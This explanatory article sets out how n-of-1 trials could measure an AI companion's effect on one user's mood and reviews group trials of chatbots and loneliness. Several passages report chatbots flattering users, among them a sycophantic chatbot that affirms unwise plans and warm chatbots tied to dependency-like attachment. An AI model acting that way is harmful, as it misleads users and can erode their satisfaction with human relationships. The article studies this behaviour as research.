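# Measuring how AI companions and chatbots affect one person's wellbeing with n-of-1 trials

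## What an n-of-1 trial is

An n-of-1 trial is an experiment on one person. The person goes through each of two conditions, such as a drug and a placebo, several times, usually in random order, and the experimenter compares how the person fares in each. Doctors have mostly used the design to find out whether a drug helps a particular patient. An ordinary trial, which splits many people into two groups, estimates an average effect, but a given patient may do better or worse than the average.

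The same doubt applies to AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not the makers built them for that. A companion could plausibly improve one user's mood and worsen another's, so neither would learn much from an average across users. They might learn more from n-of-1 trials, though companions are awkward to study this way.

### One user, eight weeks

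Take Joan, an invented user who talks with a companion app most evenings and wants to know what it does to her mood. For eight weeks she uses the app as usual in some weeks and leaves it alone in others. Every evening at nine she rates her mood from 0 to 10. Each week is a *period*, a stretch of days in one condition. Two adjacent weeks, one with the app and one without, form a *pair*, and a coin toss decides which week of the pair comes first. This *randomised order* stops Joan from saving the app for the weeks she expects to be hard. With four pairs there are 16 possible orders. Suppose her average ratings come out like this:

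| Pair | First week | Second week | App minus no app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | App: 6.4 | No app: 6.1 | +0.3 |
| 2 | No app: 5.2 | App: 6.1 | +0.9 |
| 3 | No app: 6.3 | App: 6.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | App: 6.6 | No app: 6.0 | +0.6 |

Joan's mood averages 6.3 with the app and 5.9 without it. The 0.4-point gap is an estimate of her *individual effect*, the average difference the app makes to her mood over the time studied. It can only be an estimate because Joan is in one condition each evening, and nobody can observe the mood she would have had that evening in the other. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) therefore defines the individual effect as the gap between the two possible outcomes in each period, averaged over one person's periods.

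Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024) show in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* that subtracting one average from the other gives an unbiased estimate if the outcome on a given day depends only on that day's condition, the person's lasting characteristics and passing influences confined to that day. Moods rarely fit this description. Joan may start a week without the app still cheered by the previous night's conversation, or she may miss the app all week. Either would be *carryover*, an effect of an earlier period on outcomes in a later one. The usual remedy is a *washout*, in which the experimenter leaves time between periods, or drops some days from the analysis, so that carryover can fade. If Joan ignored the first two evenings of every week, she would keep 40 of her 56 ratings.

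*Blinding* means keeping the participant from knowing which condition they are in. In a drug trial, a pharmacist can do this by putting both treatments in identical capsules, but Joan knows whether she has been chatting. *Design and Implementation of N-of-1 Trials*, the 2014 handbook of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), accepts that patients in trials of behavioural treatments will always know which one they are on. The comparison can still be fair, but according to *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2024), the intervention then includes the participant's knowledge of it. Joan's 0.4 points would therefore combine the effect of the conversations with the effect of knowing whether she is having them.

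### What repeated switching adds

Joan's table shows how a single comparison can mislead. Most people who wonder about an app would make only one, by deleting it for a week and seeing how they felt. From the second pair alone, Joan would have concluded that the app raised her mood by almost a full point, whereas the third pair alone would have suggested that it did slight harm. Perhaps the third week, with its 5.2, was just a bad week at work.

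According to AHRQ's handbook, a single switch offers virtually no protection against accidents like this. The handbook compares repetition in an n-of-1 trial to sample size in a group trial. Even four pairs leave a good deal of doubt about the 0.4 when their results vary as much as Joan's.

A bad week at work can affect all seven of that week's daily ratings, so collecting 14 ratings from one pair of weeks does not solve the problem. Konigorski and colleagues hold that a trial in which each person gets each treatment once cannot estimate individual effects. They note that people who appear to respond in a first crossover (a switch between treatments) often fail to respond in a second. They consider it unsettled how far many measurements within a period can make up for having few periods.

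Switching also guards against slow drift. Suppose the app has no effect, but Joan's mood rises by 0.1 points a week as spring arrives. Four weeks without the app followed by four weeks with it would produce a difference of 0.4 in the app's favour, as large as her estimated effect. Tossing a coin to set the order within each pair of weeks limits the false difference to 0.1, which occurs when the conditions strictly alternate. Joan happened to draw an order in which a steady trend cancels completely. AHRQ favours that order because it also protects against trends that are not steady.

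As a rule of thumb in single-case psychology experiments, the effect should appear on at least three occasions, according to professional guidelines cited in *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*. Tanious and Onghena (2019), in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, count each change of condition as one occasion. A before-and-after comparison has one change, returning to the first condition adds a second, and bringing the treatment back adds a third. Joan changes condition five times, two more than the minimum.

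### From psychology to medicine

Single-subject studies were common in the nineteenth century. They became less common early in the twentieth, when Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed statistics based on group averages. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* compares this approach to that of a lettuce farmer, who cares about the yield of the whole field, not any one plant. Experimental psychologists kept using single-subject studies. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote in 1956 that a science of the individual was within reach, and researchers in behaviour analysis developed a family of standard designs based on introducing, withdrawing and reintroducing a treatment.

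*The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) collects medicine's own scattered precedents. In 1786 Caleb Parry, a doctor in Bath, published a comparison of three kinds of rhubarb as laxatives, switching 13 patients between them. He found no advantage in the expensive Turkish kind, but he did not hide from himself or his patients which rhubarb they were getting. Fourteen years later John Haygarth, also in Bath, showed why blinding matters when he tested a fashionable metal device for rheumatism against a wooden imitation and attributed its apparent benefit to the patients' imagination. In 1953 Lancelot Hogben and Myre Sim ran a careful blinded trial in one patient, with at least eight periods on each treatment. It received little attention, and a commentator in 2011 could find only 12 citations of it.

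The modern name and form come from McMaster University in Canada. In *Determining Optimal Therapy*, Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues (1986) observed that treating a patient resembles an experiment, but one very open to bias. Their first case was a man with poorly controlled asthma who was taking theophylline along with other drugs. He went through pairs of periods, one on theophylline and one on placebo, and kept a symptom diary. He stopped after the second pair because the answer was clear to him. When the team revealed which periods were which, his symptoms had been much worse on theophylline. He gave up the drug and stayed better, on a lower dose of steroids.

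The McMaster group then opened a service for other doctors' patients and completed 57 trials within two years, 88% of which gave a definite answer. After seeing the results, 39% of the physicians changed their treatment plan. The service still closed, as did several that imitated it. Mirza and colleagues, some of whom had developed the method, blame the work of preparing matching capsules and the time clinicians must spend on the trials.

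Authors still disagree about how much of the McMaster design belongs in the definition. In *A clinician's guide for conducting randomized trials in individual patients*, the group's 1988 follow-up, both patient and clinician are blind to the order of treatments. Joan's experiment would not qualify by that standard. AHRQ's handbook describes the trials more loosely as "usually randomized and often blinded", and Schork, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring human biology with N-of-1 clinical trials*, count some single-case studies with neither feature. Requiring blinding would exclude nearly every trial that compares using a companion app with not using it. Trials that compare two versions of a chatbot can be blinded, and Campellone, Flom and colleagues, in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, ran a double-blind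 group trial of two versions of Woebot, a mental health chatbot.

### When the design fits, and how companions strain it

The handbooks largely agree on when to use an n-of-1 trial. There should be real uncertainty about what works for this person. The underlying condition should be stable or change only slowly, so that the periods are comparable. The treatment should take effect quickly and wear off quickly. The outcome should be something one can measure repeatedly, such as pain or blood pressure. Chatters, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians and researchers*, tie the timing to the length of a period, saying that the effect must appear within one period and any carryover must end before the experimenter assesses the next. AHRQ gives methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis as an example of a drug that may take longer to work than the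 patient and doctor are willing to wait.

Companions easily meet the uncertainty condition, but whether they act soon depends on the effect. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people reported better momentary wellbeing after talking with a chatbot than after journaling, particularly when the topic was negative. That kind of effect could appear in Joan's ratings the same evening. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) suggests a slower effect. Among users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Friendships take longer than a week to weaken or recover, so Joan could estimate the quick effect accurately and learn nothing about the slow one, even if the two were opposite.

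A companion's effects may also continue after the user closes it. If the app has taught Joan a better way to handle quarrels with her sister, she will still know it during her weeks off. Daza makes the general point about education, where a learner cannot easily forget a skill on request. Researchers facing this problem sometimes introduce the treatment once and don't switch back. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Therapy for Anxiety in Williams Beuren Syndrome* describes a plan to give five patients an anxiety treatment once each, after untreated periods of different lengths, between 14 and 30 days. If each patient improved only when their own treatment began, the passage of time would be a poor explanation. This design copes with lasting effects, but it lacks the repeated comparison within one person that makes Joan's table informative.

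Everyday life also affects mood, and the treatment itself can change during the trial. A drug capsule contains the same drug in week eight as in week one, but a companion may behave differently by then because the company has updated its model, and it may also have stored seven more weeks of facts about its user.

AHRQ advises against a washout when stopping treatment could harm the patient, and the same concern applies to a whole period without a companion app. A week off is a much bigger request for a heavy user than for a light one. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* mentions a woman who spent 56 hours in one week talking with her chatbot boyfriend.

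Frequent measurement is the easiest condition to meet, at least for mood. People can rate their mood on a phone every evening, but if they were asked nightly about the state of their friendships, they would mostly give the same answer.

### What has been published

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an n-of-1 trial of an AI companion or chatbot. An unannounced trial may be under way, and it could easily be missing from registries. Mirza and colleagues report that only 3% of published n-of-1 trials had registered a protocol in advance.

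The most similar study is *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions Toward AI* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Its 52 participants, recruited through a university in Singapore, spent five evenings talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five evenings journaling, for at least five minutes a night, in random order and with a two-day washout between. This is much like one of Joan's pairs, but each person went through each condition once and filled in the survey once per condition. The study therefore gives only one difference per person, and an effect on that person can't be distinguished from an unusual week. It can still support a result for the group, whose self-esteem was higher on average after journaling than after talking to the chatbot. Anyone planning a longer trial may also want to consider the dropout in this two-week study, where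 13 of the 86 people recruited missed the briefing, 15 failed to follow the protocol and 6 withdrew.

Studies that follow individual chatbot users without switching them between conditions provide even weaker evidence about cause. In *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gave 24 young Australians four weeks with MYLO, a chatbot that asks questions about the user's problems, and surveyed them weekly. Distress about those problems fell considerably among those who stayed, but only 13 completed the final survey, and people who volunteer when they feel bad often feel better a month later anyway. Informal self-experiments also exist outside journals, including a blogger's 30-day log of using a companion as therapy.

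A better template comes from a study without AI. In *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Influence of mHealth-Supported N-of-1 Trials* (2020), American volunteers used a phone-based platform to run 30-day experiments on themselves. Each picked an activity, such as meditation, gratitude journaling, exercise or helping others, and rated their stress, focus and happiness daily. The trial had six five-day periods, three with the activity and three without. According to Konigorski and colleagues, the researchers allowed only 12 of the 20 possible orders. Each allowed order switched at least three times between periods with and without the activity. None began with two periods without the activity, because the researchers feared that volunteers who had to wait ten days to start would drop out.

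## What group experiments show about chatbots and wellbeing

Almost all the experimental evidence on chatbots and wellbeing comes from group trials, in which each participant stays in one condition throughout and researchers compare the groups' averages. The main trials of 2025 and 2026 lasted two to four weeks, and their results are fairly consistent. People tend to feel a little better straight after talking to a friendly chatbot, but after a few weeks of use they are, on average, no less lonely than the comparison group. Joan can't tell from these averages whether she is an average user.

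### The trials

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how warm and personal a chatbot was. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, varied whether people typed or spoke, and what they talked about. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, varied how sycophantic the chatbot was, by which they mean how readily it affirmed the user's views.

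The other two trials compared a chatbot with something other than a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games such as Wordle. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), some new university students were assigned to text a chatbot called Sam and others to text a fellow student they didn't know.

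| Study | Participants | Length | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Five levels of warmth; personal topics or UK policy; memory of past chats or none |
| Kirk and colleagues, second trial | 1,506 UK adults | One session, then a survey a month later | The same |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | 4 weeks | Nine: text, neutral voice or engaging voice, each with open-ended, personal or non-personal conversation |
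| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people | 3 weeks, at least 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games |
| Li | 296 first-semester students | 2 weeks, daily | Chatbot, another student or a one-sentence journal |

A finding of "no difference" means different things in different rows. Fang and colleagues gave everyone a chatbot, so they could test whether voice is better or worse than text, but not whether a month with any chatbot is better than a month without one. The comparisons within each of Kirk and colleagues' trials have the same limit. Comparing Replika with word games comes closer to Joan's question, though she may do something less absorbing than Wordle on her evenings without a chatbot.

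### Setting a dose of warmth

Kirk and colleagues borrowed the idea of a dose from pharmacology. They wanted to give different people more or less of what they call *relationship-seeking* behaviour, which includes humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience, confiding in the user and signs of investment in the relationship. They used a *steering vector* rather than simply giving the chatbot a written instruction to be warm, because such instructions give only rough control over the amount and a user can talk the chatbot out of them.

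A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which the researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the dose. At 0, the chatbot behaves normally. At +1, it is at its most sociable and personal. At −1, the researchers subtract the vector, which makes the chatbot cold and formal. The trials used five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1), and each participant kept the same dose throughout.

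To find the right vector, the team had several language models write conversations in which each user message came with two alternative replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. This produced almost 16,000 training examples. The team then adjusted the vector, but not the chatbot itself, until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so the team used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta had released openly.

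The team also checked that λ controlled how relationship-seeking the chatbot was. In a separate study, 297 people rated conversations at different doses, and their ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ while the replies stayed about as coherent. The team then simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through, for instance by talking as if they were close friends. Models with written instructions shifted by around 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model, tested at doses slightly stronger than those in the trials, shifted by less than 0.25. This stability matters because participants in the cold condition could otherwise have made the chatbot warmer by asking.

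However, people who received a warmer chatbot also received a more agreeable one. The model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial helps separate the two effects because they kept the instructions about tone identical and varied only how the chatbot responded to the user's views.

Participants found the chatbot most engaging, and became most attached to it, at about +0.5 rather than at the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 is at about +0.28.

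### A brief lift in mood

In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, participants who discussed personal matters rated their mood before and after every conversation. Afterwards, those with a relationship-seeking chatbot (λ above 0) felt an average of 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than those with a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). That would be a quarter of a point on Joan's scale of 0 to 10.

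The lift shrank over the month. Mood after a conversation fell by 0.12 points per session with the warm chatbots and by 0.04 with the cold ones, a decline too small to distinguish from zero. If both trends were steady, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points between the first session and the twentieth. The warm chatbots' lead in ratings of how engaging they were also shrank, from 11 points at the start to 4 by the last session, partly because people had grown to like the cold ones more.

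Two other trials found short-term benefits, using different comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral or challenging one. Li's students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in a journal, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, UBC's own account of the study.

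### Little change after a month

Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Intervals this narrow rule out all but very small average differences.

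The topic made slightly more difference than the warmth. People who spent the month discussing their personal lives ended with marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who spent it debating UK policy. To check whether the personal conversations had done harm, the team compared both groups with participants in the second trial, who had only one session. The personal group's emotional health was no worse than theirs, and the policy group's was slightly better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations failed to provide a benefit more than they caused harm.

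That last comparison is weaker than the others because participants came from the same pool but weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other. It is also the only one that helps show whether a month of chatting is better than almost none. There is therefore strong evidence that warm and cold chatbots leave people equally well, but much weaker evidence that neither does them any good.

Li's trial made the more direct comparison. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted another student, and by around 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam and those who kept a journal. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen actively and show empathy, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But first-semester students are surrounded by possible friends, and the researchers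 say a companion might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between people who used Replika and people who played word games. Because only 155 people finished, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week and after two (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference was gone by the end of the third week. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of their nine conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

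Ibrahim and colleagues report the clearest harm. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in general emotional wellbeing. The team had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so the result needs repeating. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement was most likely to matter there. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary conversations.

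Warmth did increase attachment, which is different from wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots left people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when the week's conversations ended, and raised their stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. When the study finished, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Some of that is surely politeness, but the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had met the chatbot only once.

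### Longer studies and reverse causation

A few minutes of chatbot use a day for a few weeks is little compared with how much some companion users chat. Observational studies cover longer periods and heavier use, and they tend to find worse outcomes. Participants in these studies choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, so loneliness may lead to chatbot use rather than result from it.

The problem appears even in Fang and colleagues' randomised trial. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues responded to the first version of the paper in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*. They object that the trial randomised the type of chatbot but not the time people spent on it. They also find it implausible that an average of 5.3 minutes a day could make someone lonely, and think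 it more likely that distressed people sought the chatbot out.

Fang and colleagues had adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start. Ophir and colleagues reply with an imaginary heavy user of the chatbot whose loneliness score falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22, which is still lonelier than most people at the end. This example doesn't work very well, because 22 is a better final score than the analysis would expect from someone who started at 32, so this person would make heavy use look beneficial. The adjustment is still incomplete, however, because a single questionnaire measures starting loneliness imperfectly and can't account for later events. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, whatever they scored on the first day.

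Following the same people for longer helps establish which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries once a quarter for a year. When people's social use of chatbots increased, they tended to report more emotional isolation later. But that result depends on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling disconnected. Folk told 404 Media that he wouldn't call the pattern a spiral, since other changes in people's lives, such as moving to a new city, could be increasing both chatbot use and isolation.

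In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. Those who used the service mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing, particularly if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. But more intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing, so time on the app can't fully explain the difference. People with smaller social networks were also more likely to come for companionship, which is consistent with loneliness coming before the chatbot use.

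*Living with AI Companions* followed users for a year but provides limited evidence on whether companion use lowers wellbeing. Use at the start had no direct association with wellbeing a year later, only a small indirect one through continued use, with standardised coefficients of −0.02 to −0.03. The researchers linked continued use to less human contact and lower wellbeing using measurements of all three from the second survey, so the data can't show which changed first. For example, a user who became depressed in the eighth month might see friends less, talk to characters more and report lower wellbeing, which would produce the same pattern. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and they had used the service less intensively at the start and had lower wellbeing than those who didn't return. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it can't remove differences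 that they didn't measure.

These studies don't necessarily contradict the trials, because a year of heavy use of a companion chatbot may harm some people even if a month of short conversations doesn't change volunteers' wellbeing on average.

### Why one exposure cannot show who responds

An average effect of zero could mean that a chatbot does nothing, or that it helps half its users and harms the other half equally. Looking at how much each participant changed doesn't show whom the chatbot helped or harmed, because some people improve and others get worse in every trial, even if the treatment has no effect.

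Suppose a trial gives each person one pair of weeks, one with an app and one without, like the first row of Joan's table. For each person,

observed difference = individual effect + noise

where the noise is everything else that made one week better than the other, such as work, sleep or the weather. If the noise is unrelated to the size of the effect, then across all the participants

variance of observed differences = variance of individual effects + variance of noise

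The trial measures only the left-hand side, so any split between the two terms on the right fits the data equally well. The table below shows two invented populations who rate their mood from 0 to 10. Effects and noise both follow a bell curve.

| | Everyone responds alike | People respond differently |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the app | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Standard deviation of individual effects | 0 | 0.6 |
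| Standard deviation of noise in one pair | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation of observed differences | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| People who appear worse off with the app | 34% | 34% |
| People who really are worse off with it | 0% | 25% |
| Correlation between a first pair and a second | 0 | 0.36 |

After one pair of weeks, the two populations are indistinguishable. In each, a third of the people seem to do worse with the app. In the first population, this is entirely due to chance, and advising those people to delete the app would deprive them of a benefit. In the second, the app actually makes slightly under half of those people worse off.

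The last row shows how repetition separates them. If people really differ in how they respond, a person who did badly with the app in the first pair is more likely than others to do badly in the second, which isn't the case if everyone responds alike. Repetition also lets researchers estimate the noise for each person from the scatter of their results, as with Joan's four pairs, which they can't do with a single pair.

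The trials described above have a bigger problem, because most of their participants experienced only one condition. For a student who texted Sam for two weeks, researchers can't calculate a difference between conditions, only a change from before to after. That change also includes any effect the first term at university would have had anyway.

If changes in wellbeing vary more among chatbot users than in a comparison group of non-users, the chatbot probably affects people differently, but the extra variation doesn't identify who responded differently. Equal variation wouldn't show that everyone responds alike, because a chatbot that most helped those who would otherwise have felt worst could reduce the variation.

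Researchers can test whether the average effect differs between kinds of people. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice responded differently on the study's main outcomes, and found no sign that they did. If they had found a difference, Joan could have looked up the average effect for people who resemble her in one respect, which is more useful than the average for everybody but still isn't her own effect.

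Users' own accounts of how a chatbot affected them are also hard to interpret. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had improved their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day, but they scored no better on a standard scale of social health. They may have noticed a benefit that the scale missed, or they may have given Replika too much credit because they saw it as a friend.

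### The 23% with a "dependency" profile

Kirk and colleagues looked at individuals more closely than the other teams did, and one of their results is easy to read as a count of people harmed. Research on addiction distinguishes *liking* something from *wanting* it, since addicts may crave a drug that they no longer enjoy. The team fitted two trends to each participant's month. The trend in liking came from daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. The trend in wanting came from four weekly ratings of how sad the person felt that the week's conversations were over. They then sorted people by the direction of the two trends:

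| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed what the paper calls signals of dependency formation.

Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, 28% of participants would have shown both by coincidence (0.68 × 0.41). The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The table can therefore be explained without a distinct group of people whose wanting rises while their liking falls.

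The sorting also ignores the size of the trends. Someone whose sadness rose by one point over the month counts the same as someone whose sadness rose by 30. None of the four categories is for people who didn't change, so a participant with flat feelings and slightly erratic answers is still put in one of them. The statistical model pulls noisy individual trends towards the average, a technique called shrinkage, but a trend near zero still counts as up or down. The trend in wanting is especially unreliable because it depends on four answers to one question, and because the average rise came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

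Even with better measurement, the study could not show how the same person's month would have gone with a different level of warmth, because each participant was given only one. A person in the 23.0% may have grown bored with the chatbot and been sorry to see the study end, but the same might have happened with any version of the chatbot.

The randomised comparison is more informative. Kirk and colleagues report a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that one additional person showed the dependency profile for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. That is a difference of about 4 percentage points. Combined with their odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that the profile appeared in roughly 25% of people with warm chatbots and 21% of people with cold ones. Most of the 23.0% would therefore be seen even with a chatbot designed to avoid a relationship. The difference is about 9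 points between people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and people who discussed policy with a cold one. That comparison changes both the chatbot's warmth and the topic, but it probably resembles real companionship more closely.

The 4-point difference is evidence that warmth makes the profile more common, although the one-sided p-value of 0.025 isn't overwhelming. It doesn't show how many people warmth affected. In every 100 people, warmth might give the profile to 4 who would not otherwise have had it and make no difference to the other 96. Or it might give the profile to 25 who would not have had it with a cold chatbot, and prevent it in 21 others who would have. Both would produce 25% in the warm group and 21% in the cold group. The number of people pushed into the profile could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 25 in 100, and the trial can't narrow that range or identify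 the people affected.

To find out whether Joan is one of them, a researcher would have to give her the warm and the cold chatbot several times each and see whether the profile kept reappearing with the warm one. If each period lasted four weeks, as the trial did, four pairs of warm and cold periods would take 32 weeks.

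## Choosing the comparison, the participant and the outcome

What Joan's app does to her mood depends on what she compares it with. The app might be better for her than an evening of scrolling and worse than an evening with friends. Chatters and colleagues advise researchers to choose the comparison that answers their question, and a companion user might have any of these:

| Comparison | Question it answers | What else differs |
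|---|---|---|
| App or no chatbot | Would Joan feel better if she gave it up? | Whatever she does with the free time |
| Companion or plain assistant | Would an ordinary chatbot do as well? | Personality, memory, design and underlying model, all at once |
| Warm or neutral version of one chatbot | Does the warmth itself affect her? | Ideally nothing, though warm versions may also agree with her more |
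| Unlimited or capped use | Should she use it less? | Which conversations the cap cuts short |

Chatters and colleagues warn that trials with three or more conditions are hard to run, so Joan should pick one row.

Comparing a companion with a plain assistant is realistic. Kirk and colleagues surveyed their UK participants and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. But if Joan felt better in her companion weeks, she wouldn't know which had helped: its personality, its memory of her or the year she has already spent talking to it. She could still choose between the two apps, but a developer would need to know the cause to decide which feature to change.

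The developer would learn more from comparing a warm and a neutral version of the same chatbot, which is also the only one of the four comparisons that researchers can hope to conceal. An ordinary chatbot might be too warm to serve as the neutral version. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models tend to agree with users even without instructions to do so. The researchers therefore passed each reply from their neutral chatbot through the model a second time to remove any remaining validation.

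Capped use suits people who think they use a companion too much but don't want to stop. Some relevant evidence comes from smartphones. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (Walsh, Regan and colleagues, 2024) describes a week-long German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones and others cut their use by an hour a day. Both groups did better on life satisfaction, depression and anxiety than people who carried on as usual. Four months later, the effects were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. Capping companion use may work differently, since a cap could end a conversation just as it was starting to help.

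### What fills the evenings without a chatbot

Whatever Joan does with her free evenings becomes part of the comparison. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. Although most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also saw people in person more often. The groups did not differ significantly in mood or general wellbeing. The loneliness result is modest and a little fragile (p = 0.03), partly because 26% of the one-day group dropped out, against 14% of the two-week group. A reanalysis that corrected for dropout gave similar estimates.

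The researchers also asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. The answers varied widely, although everyone in the group had received the same instruction. About 19% of the answers described seeking more contact with people, 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 8% mentioned asking people for help instead of AI, while 42% reported little or no change.

A large group trial averages over these differences, but Joan has only four weeks without the app. If her sister visits in one of them and Joan stays up watching videos in another, she'll be comparing the app with company in one pair of weeks and with lost sleep in another.

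She might also switch to another chatbot. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension to block 36 AI services, and they checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which covered all their devices. But they could have missed someone using a different chatbot on a phone unless that person admitted it. Of the people who finished the two-week condition, 81% complied fully.

Giving up anything may also affect people, because they feel virtuous or pay more attention to their habits. To allow for this, Walsh and colleagues asked some students to cut down on water for about eight days, while others cut down on phone use, cut down on social media or changed nothing. Students who cut down on phone use became less lonely and more satisfied with life than the control groups, so restricting something doesn't by itself seem to explain the result. Those who cut down on social media gained little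 and reported more negative emotion.

Joan could make her evenings without the app more alike by always doing the same thing, such as keeping a journal. But she would then be comparing the app with journaling, so the result would also depend on how journaling affects her. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, people talked to the chatbot for about five minutes but journaled for only about one. Some of the chatbot's advantage on painful topics may have arisen because people feel low when they write about hurt feelings for a minute and then stop.

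Since Joan is deciding whether to delete the app, she should spend her free evenings as she naturally would and note what she did. The notes can help her make sense of an odd week, but she shouldn't use them to adjust the result. If she sees her friends more because she has put the app away, that is one of the effects of giving it up.

### Keeping the chatbot the same

The company behind a chatbot can replace the model during a trial. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to its article *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. An eight-week trial of ChatGPT that began in late January would have run through both changes.

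Researchers who build their own chatbot have more control. Ibrahim and colleagues used one dated version of GPT-4o throughout, through OpenAI's interface for programmers. But dated versions expire. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists several that the company planned to shut down on 23 July 2026, as part of a round of closures over three to six months. OpenAI promises to email affected customers. A few months' warning is enough to finish one person's trial, but perhaps not a series that takes a year to recruit. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping their own copy of an openly released model, such as the Llama model in Kirk and colleagues' trials. They also need to keep the hidden instructions, memory settings and voice the same throughout.

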